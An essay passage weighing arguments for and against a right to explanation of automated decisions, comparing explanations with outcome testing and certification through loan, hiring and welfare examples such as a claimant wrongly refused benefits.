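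One of his examples did begin with an individual. In 2020 a woman over 55 applied to iTutorGroup, a company that hired online tutors, and its software rejected her. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's later complaint, she applied again with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. Nobody had explained the rejection to her. She found the relevant counterfactual herself by testing the system, as Huang and Grote propose. The commission took up the case on behalf of more than 200 rejected applicants, and the company settled in 2023 for US$365,000.

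## Would testing or certifying systems protect people better than explaining them?

In Stewart's collection of disputes, people who had evidence won as often without an explanation as with one. A critic of the right to explanation could use this to argue that, if the aim is fewer bad decisions, institutions might do better to spend their money on testing their systems. Independent examiners could check the results without any applicant learning how a model works.

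### Would an explanation add anything?

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg take this furthest in *No right to an explanation*. They consider three rights people might claim: to an explanation of one bureaucratic decision, to one grounded in public reason, or to one of a whole automated system. They argue that each would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it.

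Aisha's mortgage case makes the objection that explanations are unnecessary look strong. To contest the refusal, she needs only her file, her payslips and a rerun of the decision, not an explanation of the model. If she suspected discrimination, statistics on the bank's other refusals might help her more than an explanation of her own refusal.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision about an individual, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

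People may need explanations even if wrong decisions are rare. The police hold most prisoners lawfully, yet every prisoner can ask a judge to review the detention, because nobody knows in advance which few detentions are unlawful and the harm to those few is severe. Most prisoners never ask, which keeps the cost down, and institutions could likewise explain decisions only on request. Vredenburgh would reduce the cost further by keeping explanations general. In *Can large language models help solve the cost problem*, Munch and Bjerring (2025) consider whether language models could also reduce it, although a model may give fluent reasons that aren't the ones that produced the decision.

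But the comparison with prisoners doesn't answer the objection that a right to an explanation is unnecessary. To answer it, defenders of the right have to point to errors that people could not find from their files, a rerun of the decision or the statistics. Such errors exist, because an agency can draw a bad inference from correct facts, but we can't tell from court records how common they are.

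### Can anyone supply the reasons?

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, begins with what people want explanations for, such as checking that a decision was fair or working out what to do next. On the account she uses, an event is at least partly explained by a difference maker, a factor without which it would not have happened. Many difference makers are of little use to the person asking. In her example, a mortgage applicant learns that the lender turned her down for lack of a long loan history. The lender might use loan history because it is a sign of responsible credit use, or merely because it goes with being well off, which would be less fair. To check whether the decision was fair, the applicant needs to know why loan history made a difference.

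Taylor thinks that institutions often cannot explain their automated decisions. In a very complex system, nobody may be able to identify which factors made the difference. The system also has no reasons of its own, so it cannot account for what it did. Even if institutions could explain the decisions, they would face far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever did. She recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to that without knowing how it reached its decisions.

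The first difficulty is less serious for a single decision than for a whole model, because anyone with access can test a counterfactual, however complex the model is. Nobody designed the cloud, but somebody at the bank decided to use loan history and can say why. Taylor answers that companies usually keep those reasons hidden too. But a legislature can fix that by ordering a company to disclose its reasons, though it can't fix a neural network's lack of reasons. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the people who choose opacity are often the people who benefit from it. If secrecy were enough to make us stop asking for reasons, a lender could avoid giving them by keeping them secret.

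Judging outcomes also requires reasons, because somebody has to choose which outcomes to measure. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of rich applicants and 50 percent of poor ones, and its predictions of repayment are accurate for both groups. Whether this is unjust depends on what one thinks lenders owe to poorer people, and testing can't settle that. The choice of what to measure can also hide a fault. Huang and Grote cite a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an American algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their health needs. Black patients' care cost less than that of equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. An examiner who checked the predictions against actual costs could have approved the algorithm.

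The same study is also good evidence for Taylor's approach. The researchers found the bias by comparing scores with patients' health, without needing an explanation of any individual score. Outcome tests can expose a bad target if the examiner picks a different measure from the one the developers used and can defend that choice. Defending such a choice is part of the system-level justification Pamuk asks officials to give. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect fairness and individual autonomy.

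### Trusting a medicine nobody fully understands

In *A Minimalist Account of the Right To Explanation* (2025), as Huang and Grote report it, Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo doubt that most people could use an explanation if they got one. They argue that interpreting algorithmic explanations takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which laypeople can't be assumed to have. They would move towards a medical model, in which independent institutions establish that a system is safe. Experts would document, validate and monitor the system, and the public would be entitled to assurance that the experts had done so.

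Some evidence supports their doubt. In the experiment described in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers wrote explanations of a medical AI system for the people it affected, and none fully complied with the policy they had to follow. Many read like internal documents for machine learning experts. Among the explanations of individual results meant for patients, 22 percent relied on undefined medical terms such as "microaneurysms". However, this may show only that developers write badly for outsiders, since the medical terms could have been translated. Aisha needs no training to understand "our records put your debts at 50 percent of your income".

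In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue more generally that people can trust things they do not understand. Scientists still do not fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, yet people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee medicines. Similarly, they argue, people can trust an opaque model if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms. For example, patients waiting for organs mainly need to know that the overall allocation is fair. The paper argues that an explanation should give the reasons the decision-maker actually acted on, which methods like LIME and SHAP cannot supply, whereas a justification needs only good reasons for the decision.

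Babic and colleagues argue that understanding a system does not guarantee trusting it. They imagine a simple, fully transparent system for allocating organs that is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this system would trust it less, which supports their point but is also a good argument for letting people see the rule. Suppose 50 patients on the list drive red sports cars and would otherwise have a 40 percent chance of an organ. About 18 of them would get one instead of 20, a gap that could easily arise by chance. An examiner who tested only outcomes would probably miss the rule, even if they compared patients by car.

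The comparison with medicine is weaker for loan refusals than for treatments. A patient can decline a drug, and if it doesn't relieve her headache, she will notice and try something else. Aisha cannot decline the bank's prediction, and because the bank refused her the loan, it will never find out that she would have repaid. Even in medicine, people disagree about whether testing is enough. On the Validation View, a system only has to be tested against established standards of safety and reliability. Holm (2023) distinguishes this from the Explanation View, that clinicians must also know why the system produced an output, and defends the Explanation View.

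Babic and colleagues think the law may offer a better analogy. An American appeals court usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact, does not speculate about the judge's true motives, and considers only whether the judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. But the trial court has to state reasons for the appeals court to review. The appeals court can also accept the findings of fact because both sides could see and dispute the evidence at the trial. Aisha has not had that chance, and the fact she disputes is the one that led to her refusal. By this analogy, she would be entitled to see the evidence and the stated reasons, but not the workings of the model.

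### Testing a model and testing a decision

Even an examiner who has chosen the right outcome may make the mistake of testing a system without the people who use it. Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only results matter, but points out that an accurate model does not ensure accurate decisions when people have the final say. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86 percent of the time. They got 53.9 percent right, compared with 55.5 percent without its help, because they kept their own answer in 72 percent of the cases where they disagreed with the system.

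People also make worse decisions when they trust a system too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with AI advice. Recruiters whose system was 85 percent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 percent accurate, because they put in less effort.

An examiner therefore has to test the whole procedure, including the loan officers. Schoeffer and colleagues found that feature-based explanations did not help people tell good AI advice from bad, so these experiments do not show that explanations would fix the problem. Buijsman proposes giving AI a supporting role, so that the human decision-maker can explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system.

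A bank's accuracy figures for loans leave out the people it refused, who never got the chance to repay and are the most likely to complain. A regulator could make the bank approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. The bank would lose money on some of them, but without such a sample nobody can directly measure how many of its refusals are wrong.

### When nobody can state the criteria in advance

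One objection to explanations is that they would make some decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz have in mind settings where decision-makers discover the criteria as they go, and where requiring reasons that are both true and checkable would reduce accuracy.

Suppose a foundation that funds young scientists ranked them by number of publications. Anyone it rejected could check her own count against the cutoff. But experienced judges might choose better projects by relying on a sense of promise that they refine as they read. If a judge tells an applicant that her proposal lacked originality, this may be the true reason, but she cannot check it. She could check a claim that she had only two publications, though that may not be why she was rejected. The foundation could guarantee reasons that are both true and checkable by ranking applicants only by publications, but it would probably fund worse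 science.

This is a serious objection to a general right, and Cordasco and Véliz find the same structure in AI systems. The objection matters less for most of the decisions people want to contest. A mortgage lender knows in advance that it wants borrowers who repay, and legislation sets out who qualifies for a benefit. Buijsman also notes that studies of machine learning models have not found a clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy, although accuracy can only be tested against a known right answer, which open-ended decisions lack.

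Certification has the same difficulty. If nobody can say beforehand what a good project looks like, an examiner has no agreed outcome to test the foundation's choices against, and it is hard to verify the claim that the judges are more accurate than the publication count. The rejected scientist could still reasonably ask whether the judges read her proposal and whether any of them had a conflict of interest. Cordasco and Véliz allow for such questions, which are based on fairness rather than self-advocacy.

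### Do we ask more of software than of people?

Loan officers also have trouble saying why they did what they did. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making is far from transparent, and worry that people hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how well humans can explain themselves. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in two premises in order to reject it:

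1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) describes, note that judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision. They suggest that people might apply a double standard to software because they wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. If this is right, the feeling that software is uniquely mysterious is poor evidence for a right to explanation.

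The second premise is weaker, because human decision-makers may not be transparent enough either. Jongepier and Keymolen (2022), in *Explanation and agency*, base the right to an explanation on deliberative agency and treat human and automated decisions alike, as Vredenburgh does. Neither view holds automated decisions to a higher standard, so showing that humans are opaque only means that more institutions owe explanations, which makes the right more expensive, as Taylor warned.

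Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and argue that in some situations algorithms should meet a higher standard than people. One practical reason to agree is that software can meet it more easily. A bank can rerun Aisha's application repeatedly with the correct ratio, but it cannot repeat a loan officer's decision under the same conditions with a different file. A fault in one model also affects everyone it assesses, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants he sees.

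Karlan and Kugelberg argue that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for other decisions in similar areas of policy, and that nothing justifies the distinction. Governments do rely on statistical models that few citizens understand, for example when deciding who should get a vaccine first. But a 69-year-old who reads that vaccination starts at 70 knows that the rule excludes her and can argue that it should start at 65. She could do neither if officials assigned places by a secret score, whether a computer or a committee produced it. The relevant difference is whether people can see the rule, and a right based on that would not single out automation.

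### Who gets to act

Under certification, the affected person mostly depends on others to protect her. Huang and Grote object that outcome assessment, the medical model and outright denial of the right all leave out the individual's agency, although Grote also co-wrote the medical proposal. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that opaque algorithms in life-changing decisions can prevent people from shaping their lives according to their own goals. Even an accurate system can do this, because someone correctly refused a mortgage still has to decide what to do next. Certification also may not satisfy Grant and colleagues' duty of consideration, because a certificate does not show that anyone looked at Aisha's contract for a better-paid job.

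In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) observe that individual privacy rights have historically placed too great a burden on ordinary people. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which information seems to offer a remedy but provides little real help. They would keep individual rights but pay more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on people's behalf. The Dutch parents who read that they had to repay everything, appealed and lost are probably an example of the problem.

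### One claimant among the five percent

Suppose a welfare agency's software decides 10,000 claims, 9,000 of them from people entitled to the benefit, and gets 95 percent right. It wrongly refuses 300 people who are entitled and wrongly pays 200 who are not. It correctly refuses the other 800, so 300 of its 1,100 refusals are wrong. That is an error rate of 27 percent among refusals, compared with 5 percent among all decisions.

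One of the 300 is Ruth, who lives with her brother. Her file correctly lists two adults at her address and what each earns. The software has inferred that they are a couple and added his income to hers, which puts her over the limit. She believes she is entitled to the benefit but doesn't know what went wrong.

| What the agency or regulator provides | What Ruth gains | What she still lacks |
|---|---|---|
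| The overall accuracy | Very little, since the agency could quote 95 percent to all 1,100 people it refused | Any sign that the figure holds for her |
| Error rates for different groups | A reason to ask for a review, if the agency often wrongly refuses people who live with relatives | Proof that her own refusal was wrong |
| Certification | A better chance of a correct decision in the first place | Anything to use once the agency has refused her |
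| Access to her file | Confirmation that the recorded facts are right | The inference the agency drew from them |
| A fresh decision by an official | A correction, if the official asks who the other adult is | Any way to direct the official to the mistake |
| The rule and how the agency applied it | The mistake itself, which she can disprove with two birth certificates | A remedy, if nobody has to hear her appeal |

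An explanation would help Ruth most, because hers is one of the cases that Karlan and Kugelberg call rare. Explanations look less useful across all 300 people. Suppose half of them could recognise the mistake from an explanation, and 40 percent of those appealed and won. That would correct 60 wrong refusals. If a regulator withheld certification until the agency had halved its wrong refusals, 150 people would get their money without doing anything. The other 150 would be no better off, and the agency might cite its certificate against them.

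A regulator could also make explanations and appeals a condition of certification. At the same rates, 30 of the remaining 150 people would then win their appeals, bringing the total to 180. Those appeals would also improve the tests. Buijsman argues that institutions need to know why a decision went wrong to make the right changes to their procedures. An examiner might never think to test how the software treats siblings who share a home, but would have good reason to after Ruth and a few others won their appeals.
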